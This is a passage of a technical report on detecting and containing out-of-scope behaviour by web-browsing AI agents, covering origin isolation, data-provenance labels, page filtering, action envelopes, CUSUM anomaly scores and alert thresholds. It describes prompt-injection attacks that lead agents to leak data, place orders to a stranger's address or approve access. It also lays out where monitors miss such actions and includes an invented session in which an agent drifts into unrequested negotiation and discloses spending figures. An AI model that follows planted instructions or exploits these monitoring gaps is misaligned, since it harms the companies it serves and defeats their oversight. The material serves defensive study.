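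The rule about model-written addresses is necessary because a hijacked agent could leak data, such as the company's account number, in the address of a page it opens. Checking only the origin's relevance would not prevent this. The rule might also stop the agent from writing a search address for a legitimate purpose, in which case the agent would have to type the search into the page.

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model built with Gemini. It sees only metadata about the proposed action and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the planning model receives feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The Critic can reject some actions that the origin sets permit. For example, if a planted instruction sends the agent to the password settings on a supplier's site, the origin is already in the read-writable set, but the Critic can reject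 the password change because it is unrelated to buying gloves.

Parker does not list the metadata's fields, so it is unclear whether the Critic would stop an order to a stranger's address. The Critic could compare the two addresses only if it received both. It is also only partly isolated, because the planning model reads untrusted pages and then proposes the actions that the Critic judges.

### What Chrome has shipped

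Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Without a read-only category, Chrome would have to either let the agent click and type on a competitor's glove page or bar the agent from using the page at all.

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports. In April, Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, wrote that the security team was tuning its layers of defence on real-world use. By October, auto browse had reached subscribers in India on desktop and Android, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

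The browser's source code gives more detail. Chromium (2025) publishes the agent's default settings, and a copy archived in June 2026 includes these:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Control navigation between origins | On |
| Ask the user before opening a sensitive site | On |
| Enforce a blocklist that Chrome updates separately | On |
| Confirm each navigation to a new origin | Off |
| Ask a server about each new origin, but only log its answer | Off |

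According to comments in a companion Chromium file, the confirmation normally comes from a server, not the user. The code for checking every new origin therefore existed, but the default settings did not use it. Google can override these defaults for groups of users through field trials, so a particular user's browser may not follow them.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), the most recent description, presents the Critic as part of auto browse, but says only that Google is "extending" Chrome's site isolation to limit the agent to relevant origins. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the relevance check wrongly refuses or accepts a site. Berschadski does report that Chrome's history marks background pages the agent opened as agent actions, which helps with monitoring by separating them from the employee's own browsing.

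### Tracking where data came from

Origin sets limit which sites can receive data, but an agent may still copy anything it has read to any site in the read-writable set. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the data to address this. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that isolates origins from one another, restricts scripts but not a web agent, which can read a bank statement on one site and type it into a form on another.

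The researchers built SOPBench, a set of mostly synthetic pages, to measure the problem. Ten kinds of source page, such as banking, email and pharmacy, contain private information. Five kinds of destination, such as Reddit and Google Forms, let other people see what the agent writes. In the main test, the agent completed a task on a source page and then visited a destination that contained planted instructions. ChatGPT Atlas copied the exact private data in 99 of 150 runs. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS did so in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites.

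Without planted instructions, agents leaked nothing when they visited the two pages one after the other, but they leaked data every time the destination page displayed the source page in a frame and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box. This leak is unsurprising because the request covered the frame, but it shows that data can cross between sites without an attacker.

The researchers' defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes a summary or does a calculation, the model identifies which earlier data it used, and the new text inherits their labels:

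*O*(*x*) = *O*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *O*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ …

Here *O*(*x*) is the set of origins attached to text *x*, and *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the pieces of data from which *x* was derived. If the agent is about to type *x* into a page and *O*(*x*) contains any origin other than that page's, SOPGuard pauses and prompts the user.

SOPGuard cut the leak rate in BrowserOS to zero on the benchmark. Attacks aimed at the labelling step raised the leak rate only slightly. On four sets of tasks, SOPGuard did not change the agent's success by a statistically significant amount, and it increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

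The labels have to be accurate. A simpler version, which attached every origin visited so far to every new text, labelled the data poorly and would have raised many false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the overlap between SOPGuard's labels and those of human annotators averaged at least 0.955 out of 1, even after the agent had read pages from ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested five detectors that scan pages for planted instructions, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. Chrome runs a classifier of this general kind on every page its agent sees, alongside its other defences.

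SOPGuard applies its rule without using the task, which produces odd results for the purchasing agent. If the agent copies a quotation number from `www.medsupply.example` to `pay.medsupply.example`, SOPGuard interrupts, although both hosts belong to the same supplier. The employee's delivery address comes from the request and has no web origin, so the agent can type it into any site without a warning. A stranger's address planted in a product review would trigger a warning if the agent entered it on the payment host, but not if the supplier took orders on its main site.

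That last case is an example of a wider objection. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that separating origins is not sufficient, because an agent can post private account details in a public comment on the same site, and not necessary, because many legitimate tasks move data between sites. Its test environment has 28 linked websites, 56 harmless tasks (22 of which require such a transfer) and 56 attacks. Under the worst-case assumption that the attacker chooses the model's output whenever untrusted text reaches it, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. Real models ignore many planted instructions, so these figures measure the share of attacks that SOPGuard leaves to the model to resist and do not predict how often attacks would succeed in practice.

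The researchers' own system, SPIDES, stopped every attack under the same assumption and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. It hides untrusted and confidential parts of a page from the planning model and controls where their contents can go. This requires each site's operator to mark which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them, so the purchasing company would have to persuade its suppliers to add these marks.

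### Limits within a page

*Prismata* sets limits within a page without the operator's help. If there were no such limits, an agent with permission to act on a shop's site could complete a purchase, reply to a review or open the account settings.

The system described in *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) therefore filters each page before the agent sees it. It starts with the buttons, links and form fields. For each one, it traces the path from the top of the page's element tree down to that element, and a language model decides from only the task and this path whether the agent needs the element. In the glove session, the system would keep "Add to cart" and remove "Change password". A planted review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision about the password button, because the model's input for that decision does not include the review.

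Prismata also labels each part of the page by who wrote it, whether the site's developer, another user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It moves down the tree and labels each element before reading its contents, so a heading such as "Reviews" determines the label before Prismata reads any review. Content can never receive more trust than the element that contains it. A separate model, given only the task, selects the kinds of author the task requires. Prismata then removes content from all other kinds, and it can leave reviews as text that the agent may read but not click. Ordinary code enforces these limits whenever the agent acts.

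The method fails if planted text lies on the path to a button and nothing earlier on the path reveals that an outsider wrote it. To measure how common this is, the researchers used language models to label 5,664 archived pages. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 (1.2%) contained something clickable or fillable, and 94 of those (0.10% of the total) had no earlier sign of outside authorship.

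The main experiment used GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena's test websites, with three kinds of deceptive pop-up designed to lead the agent to a malicious site. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 29.9% | 26.6% |

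The 3.3-point loss in the last row is about 11% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Since this agent fails most of its tasks anyway, the experiment is a poor basis for estimating how many completed tasks a purchasing agent that usually succeeds would lose.

The loss may come from the labelling model removing too many elements. On 20 pages, a human expert agreed with 98.7% of the elements GPT-5.4-nano kept, but the model kept only 82.7% of those the expert would have kept. Its errors were mostly cautious, which is safer but could remove a button that the agent needs.

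Filtering also adds time and expense. On 20 matched tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and the combined duration of all model requests rose from 1,650 to 4,128 seconds, although some requests ran simultaneously. Prismata saves money by reusing its labels on pages with the same structure. This would benefit an agent that returns to 30 suppliers every day more than one that researches unfamiliar sites.

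Villa and Tan exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. For example, a fake review can still persuade the agent to choose one brand of gloves over another. The order form must also remain usable, so Prismata would not by itself prevent the agent from entering a stranger's address. Prismata reads only text, so it does not protect against instructions planted in images.

### Checking the action where it arrives

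A task can limit what an action contains as well as where it happens. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) studies two actions with lasting effects. The agent either approves another company's request for access to the user's account or registers a webhook, an address where a service will send the account's events from then on.

The experiments ran on a local test server with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In the access scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete pending set-up work but did not give an address. A note planted on the page contained instructions to take an unauthorised action on another origin. Without a defence, the agent completed the action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the planted one, the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

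These rates are far higher than the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues found for injections collected from the public web. Hossen used one direct, visible note for each scenario, and some other combinations of model and note succeeded less often. For example, GPT-5.4 completed the access approval in 4 of 10 runs on a different version of the pages. The 73 runs show that the attack can work reliably, but they don't measure how often a deployed agent would encounter an attack that works.

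Claude Haiku 4.5 still completed 7 of 10 attacks after being told that only the user's task could authorise an approval. On the other version of the pages, which included labels such as "untrusted", the same instruction reduced the number to 1 of 10. A test on clearly labelled pages can therefore make an instruction look much more effective than it is.

Hossen's defence puts the check at the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service receives an envelope *E*, the set of specific actions that the task authorises. For an access approval, each entry names the company requesting access and the account concerned. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. The service completes a request *r* only if

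*r* ∈ *E*.

A request for a summary authorises no such action, so *E* is empty and the service rejects every approval.

With this check, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every one. The action succeeded in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. When the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected each submission. An envelope that named only the company would have allowed those submissions. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in 8 runs.

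These results show that the check works when the envelope is correct, but they provide little evidence about whether a correct envelope can be derived from an ordinary request. In 40 of the 70 attack runs, Hossen wrote the envelope into the configuration. In the other 30, a program derived it from the task, but it recognised only two fixed forms of request and returned an empty envelope for everything else. If the user had asked the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the check would reject a legitimate webhook, and the user would have to repeat the request with the address included.

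For the glove order, the envelope would contain the item, size, quantity and delivery address. An order sent to a stranger's address would fail the comparison even if the agent had visited only expected pages. Few suppliers are likely to accept these envelopes soon. Hossen notes that a proxy or the agent's browser can make the comparison instead when the request contains all the relevant values. In the glove session, the quantity is in the cart request and the address is in the order request, so the company's monitor would need to combine the two.

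### Task-derived scope and history compared

The table shows how a list of previously visited sites and a scope derived from the task would treat several visits in a glove session. For this comparison, the task-derived scope covers only sites and kinds of action, as in Chrome's origin sets.

| Visit during the glove order | List of past sites | Task-derived scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a new supplier's glove catalogue | Flags it | Accepts it |
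| Ordering a laptop from an approved supplier | Accepts it | Flags it |
| Paying on an unfamiliar cryptocurrency site | Flags it | Flags it |
| Reading a fake glove shop that an attacker set up | Flags it | Probably accepts it |
| Ordering gloves from a usual supplier for a stranger | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A scope derived from the task handles new work better than one derived from the agent's history, since a supplier can be clearly relevant to a request without appearing in that history. It can also expose a setting that has been wrong from the start. For example, if the task is to place a practice order on a test site, a visit to the live site is out of scope, even if the agent has always gone there.

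However, every decision depends on reading the request correctly. Suppose a relevance check wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless origins it considers, and each session involves five origins. About 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>), or 49 of the company's 1,000 daily sessions, would then contain at least one wrong refusal. A baseline built from past visits would not wrongly refuse the suppliers that the agent uses every day.

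Expected sites are harder to derive from vague requests. If an employee writes "order whatever is on the lab's list", the monitor needs the list to determine which suppliers are relevant, but using it lets anyone who can edit the list change the scope.

Research agents raise a similar problem. A question about glove safety could justify opening thousands of sites, so a list made in advance would be either too short or nearly unlimited. Checking each new origin as the agent reaches it is more practical, but a check shielded from page content can use little more than the site's name, and an attacker can register a name that suits the topic. For these agents, the scope, like the baseline, should mainly limit actions.

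The two methods make different errors, which is a reason to combine them. According to Hossen, Guo, Xu and colleagues have built a defence for tool-using agents that authorises a call only when both the user's objective and an audited record of earlier runs support it. A monitor can also treat the relevance check as evidence and add it to the anomaly score from the agent's history:

combined score = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*s*) + log<sub>2</sub>[*P*(*v* | out of scope) / *P*(*v* | harmless)].

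Here *P*(*s*) is the probability of visiting site *s* in the frequency baseline, and *v* is the verdict of the relevance check. The sum assumes that, within each kind of visit (out-of-scope or harmless), the verdict does not depend on how often the agent has used the site. Suppose the check labels 90% of out-of-scope visits and 5% of harmless ones irrelevant. An "irrelevant" verdict then adds log<sub>2</sub>(0.90 / 0.05), or 4.2 points, and a "relevant" verdict subtracts 3.2.

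| Site visited during the glove order | History alone | Verdict | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier of gloves | 15.3 | Relevant | 12.1 |
| New cryptocurrency site | 15.3 | Irrelevant | 19.5 |
| Laptop supplier with 5% of all visits | 4.3 | Irrelevant | 8.5 |
| Fake glove shop | 15.3 | Relevant | 12.1 |

With a threshold of 14, the combined score separates the new glove supplier from the cryptocurrency site, which the list of past sites alone could not do. But it misses the fake glove shop, which the list would have flagged. The company could let the agent read new sites that look relevant but require a person's approval before it orders from one.

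The laptop supplier also stays below the threshold, because frequent visits during other tasks outweigh the verdict. A separate rule for actions would fix this by raising an alert for any order from a site outside the task's scope, whatever the site's score. The glove order for a stranger would still raise no alert under either the score or this rule.

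## Turning scores into alerts and responses

A typical purchasing session produces about 40 anomaly scores, one for each visit, and the company has to use them to decide whether to interrupt the session. Which deviations the monitor detects depends on how it combines the scores, and if it is too slow, nobody can prevent the harm.

### Combining scores over a session

The simplest method is to take the session's highest score. This works well when one visit is very unusual, such as a payment on an unfamiliar site, because ordinary visits don't lower the highest score. It misses sessions in which many visits are each slightly unusual. An average or a running total would include all of these visits, but as with the Markov chain, ordinary visits lower the average and longer sessions raise the total.

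A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, corrects the running total for length. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output, where a machine can slip out of adjustment so gradually that no single part looks faulty. After each visit, the monitor adds the new score and subtracts a fixed allowance:

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*).

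Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score of visit *t*, *k* is the allowance, and the sum *S* starts at zero. The monitor raises an alert when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*.

Suppose ordinary visits score 2 on average, and the company wants to detect a drift that raises the average to 4. The usual choice for *k* is halfway between the two, or 3. On average, an ordinary visit then lowers the sum by 1, and a visit during the drift raises it by 1. In this example, *h* is 5.

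The invented session below begins as a glove order. While looking for a better price, the agent gradually starts negotiating the company's discounts, which nobody asked it to do. Both suppliers are on the approved list.

| Visit | What the agent does | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in to the usual supplier | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Searches for gloves | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Opens a glove page | 1.5 | 0 |
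| 4 | Reads about bulk discounts | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Opens the company's own discount terms | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Opens last month's invoices | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Opens older invoices | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Reads a second supplier's discount offers | 5.0 | **6.0** |
| 9 | Opens that supplier's quotation form | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | Submits the form with the company's past spending | 5.5 | 10.0 |

No single visit stands out. The first page on a new supplier's site scores 6.5 on this scale, so the company would set its threshold for single visits higher, perhaps at 8. The CUSUM passes its own threshold at visit 8, two visits before the agent sends the spending figures to another supplier. The CUSUM was last at zero after visit 3, so an investigator should start reading at visit 4.

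Keeping the sum from going below zero prevents a long run of ordinary visits from delaying an alert. If the drift began after 30 ordinary visits, the sum would still be near zero. Without this limit, it would be around −30, and a drift averaging 4 points would take about 35 visits to reach the threshold.

The next table compares the methods. Its drifting session has 30 ordinary visits followed by the ten above, and each ordinary session includes one page on a new supplier's site.

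| Session | Highest score | Average | Total | Highest CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 40 visits | 6.5 | 2.0 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary, 50 visits | 6.5 | 2.0 | 100 | 3.5 |
| One payment on an unfamiliar site, 40 visits | 10.0 | 2.2 | 88 | 7.0 |
| Slow drift, 40 visits | 5.5 | 2.4 | 95.5 | 10.0 |

The drifting session's highest score is lower than either ordinary session's, and its total is lower than the longer ordinary session's. Only the CUSUM clearly separates both bad sessions from both ordinary ones. With these settings, a separate threshold for single visits is also unnecessary, because any visit that scores above 8 (*h* + *k*) pushes the sum past 5 regardless of earlier scores.

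The allowance limits which drifts the detector can find. A drift averaging 3.5 points takes about ten visits to reach the threshold, and one averaging less than 3 may never reach it. Lowering *k* or *h* would catch more of these drifts but also raise more false alarms.

A CUSUM also cannot distinguish drift from a legitimate new task. When an employee first asks for a microscope, three pages scoring 5 points each raise the sum to 6. The order for a stranger's address leaves the sum near zero, so a mismatched address should raise an alert directly.

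### Google's layered detector

A CUSUM takes very little computation but doesn't show what the agent was doing. A language model can read the session and explain it, but running one on every session takes a lot of computation. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines lightweight statistical checks with a language model. Google announced it in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. By September it was in private preview, open only to customers Google admits.

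Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the records of all sessions and pick out unusual ones.
2. A language model examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A closer analysis looks at individual tool calls, including the history of the values that the agent passed to each tool.

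*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or clearly breaks a policy, but the pattern is unusual.

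Copying the catalogue of a supplier with 50,000 products, 100 at a time, would take 500 calls. Counting the calls would reveal the pattern, and their starting positions (0, 100, 200 and so on) would show that the agent was copying the catalogue rather than repeating a failed call. Neither would show whether the user was doing a stock check or collecting data for a competitor. The language model would have to judge that from the conversation, which might not contain the answer.

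The layers save money because the language model reads only a fraction of the sessions. If the first layer flagged 3% of the purchasing agent's sessions, the model would read 30 a day instead of 1,000. The second layer can dismiss the first layer's false alarms, but it cannot catch a bad session that the first layer missed. Anthropic also used two stages when it searched its stored transcripts for incidents.

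Google has published a test of one part of the system, a detector for sessions that generate large amounts of unnecessary text and so increase the customer's bill. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the test used simulated reviews of legal documents, some routine, some demanding but legitimate, and some deliberately wasteful. Adding the detector raised the share of wasteful sessions that Google caught from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on the demanding ones. This is good evidence that a language model can distinguish demanding work from waste after a simple check has flagged both. However, the improved system still missed about a quarter of the wasteful sessions, and the test did not cover visits to the wrong sites.

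The purchasing company could use the service only if it built its agent with Google's development kit, ran it on Google's platform and recorded the full text of prompts and responses. The built-in detectors cover risks such as tool misuse, abuse of permissions, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role. None is designed specifically to detect visits to unexpected websites, though a hijacked purchasing session might count as tool misuse. According to Pogorelec, Google is working on letting customers write their own detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. The purchasing company could then write a detector for orders that do not match the employee's request.

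### The price of checking afterwards

Agent Anomaly Detection analyses the logs asynchronously, so the agent never waits for a verdict. If one of the LLM judges that Advani tested had to approve every visit in turn, the purchasing agent would wait a total of six to eight hours a day across its 1,000 sessions.

The disadvantage is that the verdict comes after the agent has acted. Pogorelec reports that the detector for wasteful text runs about two minutes behind the conversation. In the glove session described earlier, the agent opened the item page after 22.9 seconds and placed the order after 58.3. If the item page contained a planted instruction and the same two-minute delay applied, the verdict would come about 85 seconds after the order. Even an instant verdict would be too late if it depended on a record of the order, because that record exists only after the agent has placed it.

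Detecting an out-of-scope visit late can still limit the damage. The company might cancel an order before the supplier ships it, change a password that the agent disclosed, or stop other sessions from opening the same page. None of this helps much if the agent has sent confidential data to an outside server, since nobody can retrieve it.

The company could avoid most of the waiting by checking in two steps. The CUSUM needs only a little arithmetic for each visit, so it can run before the next action. When it flags a session, the monitor could let the agent keep reading but hold any order or form submission until the language model has reviewed the session. If 30 sessions a day each waited two minutes, the total delay would be one hour a day. In sessions that the CUSUM did not flag, orders and form submissions would go through without waiting for a review.

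### Choosing a response

The possible responses to an alert differ in how long they delay the agent and how much damage they do when the alert is wrong.

| Response | Delay for the agent | Cost of a false alarm | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the visit for later review | None | A reviewer's time | Nothing to undo |
| Ask the user | Until the user answers | An unnecessary interruption | Yes, the agent continues after approval |
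| Pause the session | Until a reviewer decides | A late order, and perhaps an expired login or cart | Mostly, if the pause is short |
| Block one action | The time the check takes | A necessary step fails | Yes, someone can allow a second attempt |
| End the session | None before the session stops | The agent loses its progress and must start again | No, though the employee can repeat the request |

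Logging is the least disruptive response, but it prevents nothing in the current session. Asking the user can prevent harm, but only if the user reads the question carefully. Participants in Yan's experiment often approved out-of-scope actions, and a vague question such as "Allow this action?" makes that more likely. A specific question, such as "Send these gloves to 14 Mill Lane, which is not in your request?", gives the user something to check.

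To block an action, a system must judge it before it happens. Google offers a separate feature for this, semantic governance policies, which entered public preview in June 2026 according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A language model outside the agent compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules that the company deploying the agent writes in ordinary language. If the call fails either comparison, the system returns a denial message instead of running it.

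*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The team's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The system allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The system blocks the deletion because the user did not request it, even though no rule mentions deletion.

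The example resembles an order sent to a stranger's address, but a web agent's tool call may be only a click, without the delivery address the judge would need to compare. Google also warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends starting with a dry run, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The purchasing company could use this to count how many legitimate orders the judge would have stopped.

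Meng and colleagues found that blocking one action does not necessarily stop the agent from pursuing the same goal by another route. If the agent has followed a planted instruction, pausing or ending the session is therefore safer than blocking a single step. Ending the session can leave a task half done, with a full cart or an open return request, and does not cancel an order the agent has already placed.

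The best response depends on the next action as well as on the score. Let *p* be the probability that the action is out of scope, *H* the harm that stopping it would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless pause costs $10 and an order to a stranger costs $500, the company should pause the order whenever *p* is above about 2%. If the next action is reading an irrelevant public page, which would waste $1 of computing time, it should pause only when *p* is above 91%. The same value of *p* can therefore justify pausing an order but not a page visit. *H* includes only harm that the response can still prevent, so once the supplier has shipped the gloves, *H* for ending the session excludes their cost.

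In the drifting session, the alert comes before visit 9, when the agent has read invoices but has not sent them anywhere. Pausing the agent then would cause little disruption and would prevent the disclosure at visit 10. At the glove session's pace of about ten seconds per visit, a verdict two minutes after the alert would arrive after the agent had submitted the form.

### What an alert should contain

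A person who receives an alert needs more than the anomaly score to decide whether the agent went out of scope and what to do about it, because a score of 6 could come from a harmless new supplier or from a hijacking. Pogorelec notes that a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment.

Each of Google's findings includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. According to Google Cloud, it also includes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for the whole session, the names of the detectors that found something, and references to the recorded steps. One finding per session is easier to handle than one per visit. In the drifting session, the CUSUM is above its threshold at visits 8, 9 and 10, so one finding per visit would mean three alerts about the same problem.

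For that session, a useful alert might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "Forty boxes of nitrile gloves, size M, by Friday" |
| Current state | Paused before visit 9, with no order placed |
| Reason for the alert | The CUSUM reached 6.0 (threshold 5), rising since visit 4 |
| Expected actions | Search for gloves, compare prices, place one order |
| Observed actions | Read discount terms and invoices, then a second supplier's offers |
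| Cause of the visits | Links that the agent chose, with no redirects |
| Data sent so far | Login details and search words, only to the usual supplier |
| Permissions in use | The company's purchasing account, which can read invoices |
| Possible responses | Resume with a reminder of the task, or end the session |
| Evidence | The browser's record and the framework's trace for visits 4 to 8 |

The agent's current state determines how urgent the alert is. A reviewer can take an hour over a paused session but has to act at once if the agent is about to submit a form. The reviewer also needs the original records to check the language model's explanation, because it can be wrong and text planted on a page might influence it.

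The severity of an alert should also depend on the agent's job. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service* describes an alert for an agent that tries to fetch a login token from an internal address on Google's cloud. The alert has low severity by default, which may be reasonable for an agent that manages cloud servers. But a purchasing agent has no reason to request such a token, so the company should treat the alert as serious. For alerts that involve these tokens, Google Cloud advises customers to check their logs to see how their agents obtain them.

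The company should also test whether the confidence scores match how often sessions contain a real problem. About 80% of the sessions that score around 0.8 should contain one. If only 20% do, reviewers will soon learn to ignore the score. The company can check the scores only if reviewers record their verdict on each alert.

### How long people take

Many security teams say they lack a usable baseline for these judgments. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey, published by the security company Abnormal AI on 5 November 2026, in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for AI agents. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at doing so, according to Pogorelec. Around half said they maintained any baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for users' logins.

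About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities, a category that includes agents, than from people, which is hard to reconcile with some of their other answers. They may have been thinking of scheduled backups and other regular programs, which are much easier to predict than an agent that chooses its own steps. The survey also measures respondents' opinions of their monitoring, not its detection rate.

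Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells behavioural monitoring. In September, it announced a product for detecting risky behaviour by AI agents (Abnormal AI, *How Abnormal and OpenAI are Detecting and Responding to Rogue AI*, 2026). Two months later, 43% of respondents to its survey said they expected AI agents to be their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

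Investigating unusual activity can take hours, Pogorelec writes in an account of the survey. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took an average of 15 hours in a separate survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, which also sells security software. The purchasing agent runs 1,000 sessions in a working day, and a full working day can fall within those 15 hours. A wrong setting could affect all 1,000 sessions before anyone corrected it, and a supplier could ship a hijacked order the same afternoon unless the monitor had already held it.

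## False alarms against missed attacks

The threshold determines how many of the purchasing company's sessions a reviewer has to check. The best balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on how rare out-of-scope sessions are and how much harm they do, which a detector's published scores don't include.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the company runs its CUSUM monitor on 1,000 harmless sessions and 100 out-of-scope sessions that it staged on test copies of suppliers' sites. It records the highest CUSUM value in each session. These numbers are invented.

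| Highest CUSUM | Harmless sessions | Out-of-scope sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 700 | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | 200 | 10 |
| 5 to 7 | 70 | 20 |
| 7 to 9 | 25 | 30 |
| 9 to 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Above 12 | 1 | 15 |

No threshold separates the two groups completely. A threshold of 7 flags everything in the last three rows, which is 30 harmless sessions (3%) and 65 out-of-scope ones (65%). The other thresholds give these rates:

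| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 3% | 65% |
| 5 | 10% | 85% |
| 3 | 30% | 95% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical) against the false alarm rate (horizontal). It runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that flagged sessions at random would produce a diagonal line between them. Here the curve rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 9 raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 0.4, while lowering it from 5 to 3 raises the detection rate by 10 points and the false alarm rate by 20.

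AUROC, the measure that Zavrak and others report, is the area under this curve, which is about 0.93 for this monitor. More than nine-tenths of that area lies where the false alarm rate exceeds 10%, which would mean over 100 false alarms a day for the purchasing company. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently at the thresholds a company would use.

Changing the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. Reducing both usually takes better information. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reviews programmers' changes at OpenAI. When the model could read the whole project and run its code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change. For the purchasing agent, adding the delivery address to the record could have a similar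 effect.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Let *b* be the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* sessions, the monitor correctly flags *NbD* and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *b*)*F*, so

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

People often judge a test by its accuracy and ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

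Axelsson applied the formula to a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alerts that are real only from about 67% to 58%.

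Reviewers also have to trust the alerts. Axelsson found no computer security experiments on this, but studies of alarms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The next table gives the invented monitor's precision at three base rates.

| Threshold | 1 session in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
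| 9 | 41% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 18% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Only one entry exceeds 50%, and its detection rate is 15%. In general, at least half of the alerts are correct only if the false alarm rate is no higher than about *b* × *D*. With one out-of-scope session in 10,000 and a detection rate of 65%, the purchasing company could have at most one false alarm every 15 days and still meet that limit.

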